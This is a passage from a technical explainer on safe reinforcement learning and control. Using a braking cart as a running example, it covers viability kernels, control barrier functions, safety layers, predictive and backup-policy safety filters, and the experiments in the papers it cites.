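But the cart now needs v²/2 metres to stop, which is 18 metres at 6 m/s. If it is 9 metres from the wall and brakes as hard as the new limit allows, it hits the wall after about 1.8 seconds at √(36 − 2 × 9) ≈ 4.2 m/s, even though every input was admissible. The state (9 m, 6 m/s) was safe before the engineer tightened the limit, but now no admissible input can prevent a collision from that state.

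Removing inputs can only shrink the kernel or leave it unchanged, because anything a controller can do with the smaller set of inputs it can also do with the larger one. Whether the kernel shrinks depends on which inputs are removed. If the engineer had limited forward acceleration to 0.5 m/s² and left the brakes alone, the kernel would be unchanged, since a cart never needs to accelerate towards the wall to avoid it. The limit might also help by giving a poor policy more time before the cart reaches the edge of the kernel.

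In continuous time, engineers can check whether a set is control-invariant from its boundary alone. At every boundary state, some permitted input must stop the system from moving outwards. Lin and colleagues use this test, known as Nagumo's theorem. The boundary of the cart's kernel is d = v²/4, and the spare distance d − v²/4 changes at a rate of −v − va/2. Full braking (a = −2) makes this rate zero, so the cart moves along the boundary, but braking at a = −1 makes it −v/2, so the cart crosses the boundary.

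Lin and colleagues call it intrinsic infeasibility when no controller can keep the system inside the set with the inputs available. The engineer must then either choose a smaller set or change the machine, for instance by fitting stronger brakes. This problem is easy to miss if the analysis ignores input limits, since without them one can almost always make a set invariant on paper. *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function* (Liang and Lo, 2022) criticizes earlier methods for generally ignoring these limits.

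Tighter input limits do improve safety for some systems. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) considers what an attacker who controls the inputs could do. In its example, the limits on two inputs start at 8 and 10. When they are reduced to 7.54 and 5.14, no permitted sequence of inputs can drive the system into a dangerous region. Keeping it out of a second region as well requires limits of 1.77 and 0.76.

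Limiting the inputs keeps the state inside a set only if the effects of old inputs fade, as they would for a cart held by a spring with some friction. Without the spring and friction, the cart keeps any speed it has gained, and even a tiny forward acceleration will eventually bring it to the wall. No input limit above zero can rule that out.

### State constraints that conflict

If two input constraints both allow some input, a policy can apply that input in every state and satisfy both forever. Two state constraints may be impossible to satisfy together even when each can be satisfied forever on its own. Suppose that the cart must not hit the wall and must also never drop below 3 m/s towards it. The cart can satisfy the first constraint by stopping and the second by maintaining its speed, but it cannot satisfy both, because a cart that keeps moving towards the wall at 3 m/s or more eventually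 hits it.

The state (9 m, 6 m/s) lies in the kernel of each constraint taken separately, but from there the cart must violate one of them within three seconds. The kernel for both constraints together is empty, so it is not the intersection of the separate kernels. An engineer therefore has to run the recursion on all the constraints at once.

The engineer also has to be careful about stopping early, because each round in this example removes only the states closest to the wall. A cart 3 kilometres away and moving at 3 m/s is still in the set after 1,000 rounds, even though it too will eventually hit the wall.

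Unlimited brakes would not resolve this conflict, but some conflicts arise only because the inputs are limited. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) describes a vehicle heading into a corner between two walls. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² forwards or backwards and, independently, at up to 1 m/s² to either side. Suppose the walls are at 45° to its path and the vehicle is 0.25 metres from the corner, moving at 1 m/s.

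If there were only the left wall, the vehicle could avoid it by braking fully while accelerating fully to the right. It would then lose speed towards that wall twice as fast as by braking alone, which is just enough. To avoid the right wall, it has to brake and accelerate fully to the left. It cannot accelerate in both directions at once, and it needs 0.5 metres to stop by braking in a straight line, so it will hit one of the walls even though it could avoid either one alone.

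*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) identifies a class of systems in which such conflicts do not arise. These systems have upper and lower limits on several quantities and as many inputs as quantities, and the inputs can influence each quantity independently. The paper proves that if the inputs are unbounded, some input always satisfies the conditions for all the limits at once. The vehicle in the corner belongs to this class, and with unlimited brakes it could slow down at 2 m/s². The cart that must keep up its speed does not belong to this class, because it has only one input to control both distance and speed.

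Breeden and Panagou address this by planning for each constraint as if the inputs were more limited than they are. This makes the safe set smaller, but under certain conditions it leaves enough input in reserve to satisfy several constraints together. Where the reserve is too small, they use an algorithm to remove the states in which the constraints still conflict.

A state constraint can conflict with an input constraint in the same way. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that a controller may be able to satisfy each constraint separately but not both at once. This happened to the cart with weaker brakes at 9 metres.

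### Invariance without stability

Engineers often find invariant sets using stability analysis, for which control theory has well-developed tools. A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which a given policy brings the system to a chosen resting point. Berkenkamp describes how to find one with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If the function decreases at every step from every state below some level except the resting point, a system that starts below that level stays below it and ends up at the resting point. The states below the level therefore form a positive invariant set. If this set lies inside X, a system that starts in it always satisfies the state constraint under that policy.

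A small example shows how this works on the cart, although it is simple enough to solve without a Lyapunov function. Suppose the cart should come to rest 5 metres from the wall, and its policy is a = (d − 5) − 1.5v, clipped to the range from −2 to 2. Clipping never takes effect if the cart starts in the parallelogram with corners at (3 m, 0 m/s), (7 m, 0 m/s), (9 m, 4 m/s) and (1 m, −4 m/s), where negative speeds are away from the wall. The cart is then at rest at exactly 5 metres after two seconds. It never leaves the parallelogram, and every state in the parallelogram is at least 1 metre from the wall.

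Outside that region, the same policy can be dangerous. A cart at rest 100 metres from the wall can easily stay safe, so its state is in the kernel. Under this policy, however, it accelerates for nine seconds and reaches 18 m/s with 19 metres left. It then brakes fully, but it needs 81 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. The policy is stable around its resting point, but the cart started outside the region of attraction.

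According to Ong and colleagues, estimates of regions of attraction are conservative, and input limits shrink them further. One way to enlarge such a region is to add every state from which a known backup policy can reach it within a fixed time without violating a constraint on the way. Ong and colleagues do this with several backup policies and combine the resulting regions. In simulations of spacecraft with severe input limits, this significantly expanded the region in which the spacecraft could operate safely.

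A policy can satisfy a state constraint without attracting the system to a single point. Suppose a policy just brings the cart to rest and leaves it there. If the cart starts 9 metres from the wall at 6 m/s, it stops at the wall, and if it starts 20 metres away at the same speed, it stops 11 metres short. The resting points differ, but the cart satisfies the constraint forever in both cases.

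## Rewriting a state constraint as a limit on inputs

An engineer who knows the dynamics and the viability kernel can rewrite the wall constraint as a limit on acceleration. In each state of the kernel, the controller may apply only inputs that keep the cart in the kernel. The resulting input constraint changes as the cart moves.

### The safe action set

If K is the viability kernel, the safe action set of a state x is

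A(x) = {u in U : f(x, u) is in K}

Because K is control-invariant, A(x) is nonempty for every state x in K, so a controller that starts in K can always choose an input from A(x) and never violate the state constraint. The rule is no stricter than necessary, because any input outside A(x) makes a violation certain.

A cart is 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 5 m/s, with accelerations limited to between −2 and 2 m/s². If it applies an acceleration a for one second, it will then be 5 − a/2 metres from the wall and moving at 5 + a m/s. If it brakes fully from then on, its distance from the wall will be 1 − 1.5a metres after one more second and −1 − 2.5a metres after two. The second distance is negative unless a ≤ −0.4, and later whole seconds add no stricter condition, so the safe action set is [−2, −0.4].

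Coasting (a = 0) is within the input limits, but a cart that coasts for one second at 5 m/s from 10 metres away will hit the wall. It is then 5 metres away and still moving at 5 m/s, and full braking carries it 4 metres in the next second and 2 in the one after, which puts it one metre past the wall. At the same speed, every input from −2 to 2 is safe at 20 metres, but only full braking is safe at 6 metres.

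A designer who can calculate these limits can build them into the policy in the same way as ordinary input constraints, for example by clipping. The limits are hard to calculate because, for most systems, nobody can compute the kernel.

### Sets of state-input pairs

Engineers usually have to use a set smaller than the kernel, so it helps to know which smaller sets still work. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, by Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, answers this question by treating a state and an input as a single pair (x, u). The viable set contains every pair whose next state lies in the kernel. For the cart, the state (10 m, 5 m/s) paired with a = −1 is in the viable set, but the same state paired with a = 0 is not.

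The projection of a set of state-input pairs is the set of states that appear in it with at least one input. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe call a set of pairs a control constraint if applying any pair in it leads to a state in the set's projection. A policy that always chooses from a control constraint is safe when started from any state in the projection. The viable set is the largest control constraint.

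Not every subset of the viable set is a control constraint. For example, the pair of (9 m, 6 m/s) with full braking is viable, but it takes the cart to (4 m, 4 m/s), and a set containing only that pair has no input for the new state. Adding full braking at (4 m, 4 m/s) and at (1 m, 2 m/s), and a = 0 for a cart at rest at the wall, makes the set a control constraint. Removing any of these four pairs except the one for (9 m, 6 m/s) would allow the cart to reach a state for which the set has no input.

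This matters when someone tightens a constraint that already works. Suppose an engineer calculates the viable set for brakes of 2 m/s² and then, for passenger comfort, deletes every pair with braking harder than 1 m/s². The remaining pairs are all viable, but the state (9 m, 6 m/s) has lost its only input, and a cart at 15 metres and 6 m/s is still allowed to coast into that state. According to Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, deleting pairs from a control constraint is harmless if every state in the projection keeps at least one. If some state loses all its inputs, the engineer must run the elimination procedure again, this time deleting pairs instead of states.

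### Checking only the next state

Checking only that the next state satisfies the original constraint is not enough, as the example of the cart coasting from 6 metres showed. It is tempting because it takes almost no computation. For the cart, the check requires d' ≥ 0, which gives the rule a ≤ 2(d − v).

Suppose the limits are now −1 and 1 m/s², and the cart is 9 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 6 m/s. The rule allows any a up to 6, so it permits full throttle, which leaves the cart 2.5 metres from the wall a second later. But the collision was already unavoidable at the start, since even full braking from there would put the cart at d = −1 after two seconds. The check fails only a second later, when no permitted input satisfies it.

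*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) constructs another system in which this happens. One-step safety is enough only when the system can always undo its last action within one step. A cart that can only brake doesn't meet this condition, though one whose controller set the speed directly would come close.

### The safety layer

A well-known method for safe exploration looks only one step ahead. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) aim for no violations at any point in learning, and they assume that nobody has written down the dynamics. They add a final "safety layer" to a neural network policy. This layer changes each proposed input as little as possible to satisfy a predicted constraint.

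Each constraint concerns a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit C. For the cart, c could be −d. A small network g predicts how much the input changes this quantity in one step:

c(x') ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u

The layer then looks for the input closest to the proposal u₀ for which the prediction is at most C. Because the prediction is linear in u, the answer is a formula, provided that at most one constraint forces a correction at a time:

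λ = max(0, (g·u₀ + c − C) / (g·g))

u = u₀ − λg

With several constraints, the layer applies the correction with the largest λ. This takes a few multiplications, and the learner can send gradients through it. The formula does not include the input limits, so the result may need clipping afterwards, and the clipped input may no longer satisfy the predicted constraints. Assuming that only one constraint is active also looks risky in a corner between two walls, though Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no trouble in their tests.

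A more serious limitation is that the model has no term for the change that occurs when the input is zero. For the cart, the true one-step change in −d is v + a/2, so the model omits v. If the training inputs are random and equally likely to push either way, the best fit is g = 1/2. With a margin of m metres before the wall, the layer's rule becomes a ≤ 2(d − m), which does not depend on speed. When the cart reaches the margin at full throttle, the layer cuts the throttle to zero and lets the cart coast, whether it is moving at 1 m/s or 6 m/s.

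The missing term may also explain a result that Dalal and colleagues call counter-intuitive. When they held one random input fixed throughout each training episode, the network predicted better but the safety layer worked worse. In such recordings, speed is correlated with the input, so the network can use g to predict motion that comes from speed. This improves its predictions but makes g a worse estimate of the effect of changing the input.

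Dalal and colleagues argue that in physical systems such as cooling plants, robot arms and vehicles, adjusting the input for one or a few steps can keep a quantity within its limit, if the limit leaves enough slack for inertia. They say that keeping a quantity within its limit may be intractable for an arbitrary system, because some actions have long-term effects.

The margin needed depends on speed. A cart that brakes at 2 m/s² from the edge of the margin needs 9 metres to stop from 6 m/s, but 36 metres from 12 m/s. A fixed margin therefore works if something else limits the speed, such as friction or a small arena. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, describe the issue in terms of relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate a constraint before the input appears. A limit on position has relative degree 1 if the controller sets velocity and 2 if it sets acceleration,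 and with a higher degree the controller must act earlier. They note that Dalal and colleagues handle the higher degree only experimentally, by enlarging the margin.

The experiments covered both cases. In two tasks, the controller set the velocity of a ball that had to chase a target inside a unit interval or cube, and the layer began correcting 0.1 from the edge. In the other two, it set the thrust of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. The corridor was 1 wide, the margin was 0.05, and damping slowed the ship. Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 episodes of random inputs per task and then ran the learning algorithm DDPG ten times on each. They counted no violations in any run with the safety layer. When they instead penalized the learner for getting close to the walls, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at all six widths they tried for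 the penalized zone. On the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer converged.

These are good results for such a simple method, but the violation count leaves out the 1,000 random episodes used to train the network. Each of those episodes ended at a time limit or a violation, so the network learned partly from violations. Dalal and colleagues reply that a real plant has a conservative backup controller that takes over at the limit, and that the operator can set this limit below the dangerous value. On such a plant, the backup controller provides the safety during data collection, and the layer reduces how often that controller has to step in.

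### Control barrier functions

To guarantee that a state constraint holds for more than one step, a method needs a control-invariant set, which learning by trial and error does not supply. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

One way to describe a control-invariant set is by the sign of a function h, positive or zero inside the set and negative outside. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, give a version for systems that move in steps (with the opposite sign). The set must lie inside X, and in every state of the set some permitted input must give

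h(x') ≥ β·h(x)

for a chosen β of at least 0 and less than 1. Such an h is a control barrier function. The controller may apply any input that satisfies the inequality.

For a cart moving towards the wall, the spare distance h = d − v²/4 works because full braking never reduces it, so a suitable input always exists. At 10 metres and 5 m/s, the spare distance is 3.75 metres. With β = 0, the controller may use all of it in one second, and the limit is a ≤ −0.43 m/s². This is slightly stricter than −0.4 because the function also stops the cart from touching the wall between whole seconds. With β = 0.5, the controller must keep at least half of the spare distance, so it has to brake at 1.15 m/s² or harder. A larger β makes the cart brake earlier, so it loses some speed but approaches the edge of the set more gently.

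The obvious choice, h = d, fails. With β = 0.5, it allows a cart 10 metres away and moving at 5 m/s to coast for a second, because the remaining 5 metres is exactly half of 10. After that second, no permitted input can satisfy the inequality. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) deals with such cases by looking for a control-invariant set inside the original one.

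In continuous time, the inequality limits how fast h may fall. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), any controller that uses only inputs that a valid h allows keeps the set invariant, as long as the controller's output does not change too abruptly with the state and h has a non-zero slope at the boundary. So the same h can protect the system whether its policy is good, bad or still learning.

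The function is used in a safety filter, which checks each proposed input and replaces an unsafe one, usually with the closest safe input. If the dynamics are linear in the input, the continuous-time condition is too, and a computer can find the closest safe input quickly. In discrete time the search can be much harder, especially when h is a neural network. He, Shi and colleagues avoid this by learning a function Q(x, u) that scores the state and input together. An input is allowed if Q ≤ 0, and every allowed input must lead to a state that has an allowed input of its own. Q is essentially a control constraint written as a function. They make Q quadratic in the input to keep the search easy, and they add margins so that small learning errors do not break the guarantee. They aim for safety after learning and explicitly do not address safe exploration.

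Using a barrier function is the easy part. Finding a valid h is as hard as finding the invariant set.

### Planning a way out

A controller can also avoid describing the set. Before applying an input, it can search for a complete plan that starts with that input and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) call this a predictive safety filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*.

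At every step, the filter searches for a sequence of N inputs. The inputs and predicted states must all satisfy their constraints, and the last predicted state must lie in a small terminal set where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For the cart, the terminal set could be all states at rest in front of the wall, with a = 0 as the controller. Among the sequences that qualify, the filter picks one whose first input is as close as possible to the input the learner proposed. It applies that first input and searches again at the next step.

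When a new search fails, the filter continues with the rest of the last successful plan, which still ends in the terminal set. If searches keep failing, the system follows that plan to its end, and then the terminal controller takes over. A single successful plan at the start therefore guarantees safety from then on, as long as the predictions are exact.

The terminal condition distinguishes this from simply looking further ahead. The table shows which accelerations pass for the cart at 10 metres and 5 m/s, with limits of ±2. In the middle column, an acceleration passes if the cart can then stay in front of the wall for N steps. In the right-hand column, the cart must also be at rest after N steps.

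| N | In front of the wall for N steps | Also at rest after N steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | none |
| 2 | −2 to 0.67 | none |
| 3 | −2 to −0.4 | −2 to −1 |
| 4 | −2 to −0.4 | −2 to −0.5 |
| 5 | −2 to −0.4 | −2 to −0.4 |

Without the terminal condition, a check with a short horizon can allow unsafe inputs, and the cart may crash. Adding the condition makes the check rule out some safe inputs instead, which reduces performance but not safety. At N = 4, for example, the cart must stop without rolling back. A fifth step lets it reverse briefly before coming to rest, which gains the last 0.1. Both checks need more steps at higher speeds. An engineer who is unsure how long a horizon the system needs should prefer the check with the terminal condition, because it errs towards caution when the horizon is too short.

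Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of the bottom, and the filter planned 20 steps ahead. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, about 30 seconds in total, with no violations. The same learner violated the constraint without the filter. The filter used a model learned from data and tightened the constraints to allow for the model's errors, so the proof guarantees safety only with a chosen probability.

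### Backup policies

Searching for a plan at every step can take too long on a fast-moving machine. A quicker method uses a fixed backup policy, such as "brake at full strength", which brings the system to a small known safe set and keeps it there. To test an input, the controller predicts the next state, simulates the backup policy from there, and checks whether the system reaches the safe set without violating a constraint. States that pass this test are recoverable. The simplest filter, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes it, applies the proposed input if the next state is recoverable and the backup policy otherwise.

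The recoverable states form a control-invariant set, since the backup policy keeps the system among them. This set may be much smaller than the kernel, for instance if the backup policy brakes too gently.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters of this type and attributes some of their excess caution to the fact that they often judge safety by what the backup policy could do next, even when the learner's own policy would have stayed safe. For example, suppose a cart moving at 5 m/s must stop within 16 metres, and the learner's policy will coast for one second and then brake at 2 m/s². The cart would stop with several metres to spare. But the backup policy brakes at only 1 m/s², so it would need 12.5 metres to stop the cart after the second of coasting, when only 11 metres would remain. Model predictive shielding, a filter that checks only whether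 the backup could safely take over after one step, therefore rejects coasting.

Another filter, gatekeeper, also tries later switching times. After two seconds of the learner's policy, the cart would be 7 metres away and moving at 3 m/s. The backup needs only 4.5 metres at that speed, so gatekeeper lets the policy continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and they treat model predictive shielding as a special case of gatekeeper. Gatekeeper can try later switching times only because it predicts the policy's actions several steps ahead.

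The third filter, the backup control barrier function, uses the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path as the function h. Among the inputs that keep this margin from falling too fast, it looks for the one closest to the desired input. It does not switch between two policies, and although the backup policy defines the safe set, the controller never has to apply it.

### Learning the backup policy: PS2-RL

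A better backup policy gives a larger set, so it makes sense to learn one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, by Yun, Li and Azizan, does this with a two-phase method called PS2-RL.

The designers begin with a small region around a resting point or steady motion, and a simple linear controller that provably keeps the system there. In the first phase, a learner is trained to reach this region from elsewhere. It scores βᴺ if it arrives safely in N steps, and 0 if it violates a constraint or never arrives. If β = 0.99, arriving in 10 steps scores 0.90 and arriving in 50 scores 0.61, so training favours safe routes and, among those, short ones.

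At each decision, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. If the simulated path reaches the certified region safely, that path proves the state is recoverable, so nobody has to prove anything about the policy's neural network. A badly trained backup policy shrinks the recoverable set, but it cannot make an unsafe state count as recoverable.

In the second phase, another learner trains on the actual task, with a backup-barrier filter as the last layer of its policy. The layer replaces each output with the nearest allowed input, and gradients pass through it. Yun, Li and Azizan prove that the combined policy is safe for any parameter values of the task network, trained or not, which is the same form of guarantee an ordinary input constraint gives. They also prove that the only policies the layer prevents the network from representing are those the backup policy cannot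 certify.

The proof needs more assumptions than the proof for input constraints. The designers must know the dynamics exactly, the system must have no noise, the input must enter the equations linearly, and every starting state must be recoverable. The software also checks the backup path only at a finite number of points and acts only at intervals, so safety between those points and times depends on smooth dynamics and a fast enough controller.

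Yun, Li and Azizan tested PS2-RL in simulation on two tasks whose reference paths deliberately left the safe set, so the system could not follow the path exactly and stay safe. In one task, a wheeled vehicle had to follow a weaving path that swung 2.5 metres to each side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre line. In the other, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres while staying below a 3-metre ceiling. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes after each training run. The table shows the quadrotor results, where a lower error means that the quadrotor followed the loop more closely.

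| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last two rows differ only in the backup policy. From states relevant to the task, the learned policy recovered in 84% of cases and the hand-designed policy in 60%. Near the ceiling, where the task is hardest, the learned policy recovered in 69% of cases and the hand-designed policy in 36%. The hand-designed barrier function did badly because its condition on height could use only thrust. Tilting the quadrotor also affects its height, but with a longer delay.

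On the vehicle task, PS2-RL was again safe in every episode, with a sideways error of 0.53 metres, compared with 0.97 for the hand-designed backup. Model predictive shielding was safe in only 97.8% of episodes, although it is built on the same kind of argument. Yun, Li and Azizan link these violations to the filter acting only at sampled moments in the test. A safety proof may not hold for software that differs even slightly from the system the proof describes.

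Removing the layer after training left the quadrotor safe in none of the episodes. Training the task network without the layer and adding it only afterwards made every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the network trained with the layer in place. So the layer provides all the safety, as a mask does for invalid moves in a game.

The method required moderate computation. On one graphics processor, the first phase took about 40 minutes for the quadrotor and the second took 13 hours, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two side walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities but raised the decision time by only a third. The computation needed to simulate the backup path and its sensitivity to the input grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, not exponentially. *SAFTER* (2026) also trains a policy through a backup-based filter, and it mentions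 an earlier method, RLBUS, that learns a neural backup policy to enlarge the recoverable set.

### Unsafe inputs that a constraint can ignore

All these methods try to exclude every unsafe input, which is more than is necessary for a given policy. If the filter always applies the allowed input closest to the policy's proposal, it will never apply an unsafe input that is further away than an allowed safe one, so that unsafe input can safely stay on the allowed list.

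Suppose the policy proposes coasting, an input of 0, at 10 metres and 5 m/s. The nearest safe input is −0.4. The unsafe inputs that are at least as close to 0 are those above −0.4 and up to 0.4. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe call the set of such state-input pairs the critical set. If a constraint excludes these inputs and allows −0.4, the filter still chooses −0.4, even if the constraint wrongly allows everything from 0.5 to 2.

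Their theorem generalizes this to any closed set of allowed pairs that includes the safe input nearest to the policy's proposal in every state of the kernel. With such a set, the filter behaves exactly as it would with the whole viable set if and only if the allowed set contains no critical pair. The filter always picks an input at least as close to the proposal as the nearest safe one. An unsafe input that close would make a critical pair, so if the set contains no critical pairs, the filter's choice must be safe. If the set does contain a critical pair, the filter would choose the unsafe input over the nearest safe one, or could choose either if they were equally close.

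This reduces what a learner has to find out and suggests where to look. A learner that follows its policy through the current filter keeps reaching whatever part of the critical set it has not yet excluded, so it needs no separate exploration.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe tried this on a toy system with one state variable and one input. The policy was a fixed straight-line rule, and the learner started from a cautious estimate of the allowed pairs. It ran for 20 episodes of at most ten steps and collected 196 samples. Afterwards the filtered policy was safe when started from nearly anywhere in the kernel, and it differed from the ideal one by 2% of the input range on average and 10% at most. The learned set was still missing 43% of the viable set, because the learner had mapped only the part that its policy used.

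The system failed four times during these 20 episodes, the last in episode 15. That is few for a learner without a model, but it is not safe exploration, because the learner found parts of the critical set by crashing. The theorem describes which constraints work, but not how to learn one without failures.

The saving also depends on the policy staying the same. In a second experiment, the policy drew its inputs at random from the whole range. This made every unsafe input critical, so the learner had to map almost everything, and after 197 samples it was still 9% short of the viable set. On the cart, if the policy switches from proposing 0 to proposing 1, the constraint that wrongly allowed 0.5 to 2 allows the new input, and the cart hits the wall. A policy that is still learning changes with every update, and Massiani, Heim and Trimpe acknowledge that the critical set changes with it. To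 guarantee safety for such a policy, an engineer has to exclude every unsafe input it might come to prefer, which in practice can mean all of them.

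## Which guarantees survive the rewriting

A policy with built-in input limits obeys them whatever it has learned. Rewriting a state constraint as a set of safe actions turns it into an input constraint, but the guarantee may not be as firm as for built-in limits, and a learner confined to safe actions may not find a good policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that with an ideal safety filter, and if the paper's premises hold, the learner is safe throughout training and loses no performance in the long run.

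### The theorem

Oh and colleagues describe a filter as a function φ(x, u) that takes the state and the proposed input and returns the input to apply. They call it perfect if two conditions hold in every state x of the viability kernel:

- φ(x, u) lies in the safe action set A(x), whatever u is.
- φ(x, u) = u if u already lies in A(x).

A perfect filter may choose any safe input, not only the one closest to the learner's proposal. For the cart at 10 metres and 5 m/s, the safe inputs run from −2 to −0.4. If the learner proposes coasting, one perfect filter might apply −0.4 and another might brake fully. If the dynamics include noise, an input counts as safe only if every possible next state lies in the kernel.

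The theorem has four main premises, along with some technical ones:

- Every training episode starts in the kernel.
- A perfect filter exists and stays the same throughout training.
- The dynamics and the rule for rewards do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded, so no single step can earn or cost more than some fixed amount.

Under these premises, every trajectory stays in the kernel during training, whichever algorithm produces the policies. An algorithm proven to converge on ordinary reinforcement learning problems also converges with the filter in place, if its usual conditions still hold, such as trying every input often enough. If the learned policy's expected reward is within ε of the highest that any policy can achieve through the filter, then the expected reward of the policy and filter together is within ε of that of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

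The filter has to stay on after training, because the learned policy may still propose unsafe inputs. It should also be the same filter that was used in training. A learner trained with the filter that applies −0.4 may have learned to propose 0, which works just as well under that filter as proposing −0.4. If an engineer then installs the filter that brakes fully, the cart is still safe but stops 3.75 metres short of the wall.

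### Why the proof works

The safety guarantee follows from the definition of the safe action set, because a filter that applies only safe inputs keeps the system in the kernel. Like the proof for input constraints, this argument does not involve the learner's parameters.

To show convergence, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the system, so that proposing u in state x has the effect and the reward of applying φ(x, u). Because neither the filter nor the dynamics change, this is an ordinary learning problem, and existing convergence proofs apply directly. Their examples are Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and input, and some methods that train a policy alongside an estimate of its value. Few such proofs cover large neural networks, so the convergence part of the theorem is less useful for most practical systems than the safety part.

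The last part compares two equations. Let V(x) be the highest expected total reward that a learner can earn from state x through the filter. It satisfies

V(x) = max over u in U of [ r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ · E V(x') ]

where r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E is the average over the possible next states x'. As u runs through all possible proposals, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe action set. It never leaves that set, and every safe input is a proposal that the filter passes unchanged. Maximizing over proposals is therefore the same as maximizing over safe inputs, which gives the equation for the best safe policy.

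The equation has only one bounded solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. If two guesses for V differ by at most d anywhere, putting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd, where γ < 1. The right-hand side leaves a solution unchanged, so two bounded solutions must be the same. The best filtered reward and the best safe reward are therefore equal.

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar contraction result for a learner restricted to the inputs that a fixed rule permits. The proof does not require the rule to come from a viability kernel, so a learner can converge to the best policy the rule permits even if the rule does not keep the system safe.

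The proof is short because most of the result follows from the definition of a perfect filter. Building such a filter requires the exact kernel, which engineers cannot obtain for most systems.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In the goal task, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars. In the circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle. The car had to stay inside a square wall in both tasks. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

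Each observation of the car contains 72 measurements in one task and 40 in the other, far too many to compute the kernel on a grid. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a fallback policy and built two filters around it. The rollout filter tests each input by simulation, like the backup-policy filters described earlier, and requires the car to come almost to a stop within 100 steps. The value-based filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the car can still stay safe.

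With the rollout filter, the car committed no violations in any run. With the value-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than with either unfiltered method, CPO or a version of SAC that ended the episode at the first violation. Both filtered learners finished with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the learner with the rollout filter also learned faster and finished with a higher reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward there favours high speed, so an unfiltered learner spends much of its training hitting the wall.

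The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, at least 13 times as long as the task policy. The rollout filter also used a simulator that matched the car exactly, which an engineer with a real car would not have. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept the ones with the best results, so its violation count probably makes it look safer than it is.

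These experiments support the claim about safety better than the claim about optimality. Neither filter is perfect, since a learned fallback policy cannot be expected to recover from every state in the kernel. Nobody knows how much reward the best safe policy would earn on these tasks, but the results show that a system with a good filter can earn at least as much as standard methods.

### What fails with each premise

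If an episode starts outside the kernel, no policy can guarantee safety. The cart at 8.9 metres and 6 m/s is bound to hit the wall. With noise, a system might stay safe by luck, but Oh and colleagues prove that the chance is always below 100%. This matters when training episodes start from random states.

A filter that is too cautious keeps the system safe, and the learner still converges, but not to the best safe policy. Suppose the cart can brake at 2 m/s² but the filter is designed for only 1 m/s². At 16 metres from the wall, the kernel allows speeds up to 8 m/s, but the filter allows only about 5.7 m/s. The learner can never try a higher speed there, however long it trains.

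If the filter is too permissive, the safety guarantee fails. Learning can make this worse when the reward is highest near the limit. A learner that gets more reward for arriving sooner will tend to settle on the late braking that the filter wrongly allows.

Which guarantee fails depends on what changes during training. If a designer moves the target, the rewards change and the convergence proof no longer applies, but the cart remains safe. If the dynamics change, the set of safe actions changes too, and a filter built for the old dynamics may allow a collision.

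Unbounded rewards affect only learning. Suppose the designer discourages the cart from getting close to the wall by subtracting 1/d from the reward, where d is the distance to the wall. A cart that stops exactly at the wall is safe, but its penalty is infinite, so the argument about V fails unless the penalty is capped.

### Brakes that are weaker than the model

Suppose an engineer computes the kernel assuming the brakes can slow the cart at 2 m/s², but the real brakes deliver at most 1.6 m/s². The cart is 9 metres from the wall and moving at 6 m/s. According to the model, it can stop just in time, so the filter commands full braking. But the cart needs 6²/(2 × 1.6) = 11.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall after about two seconds at √(36 − 2 × 1.6 × 9) ≈ 2.7 m/s.

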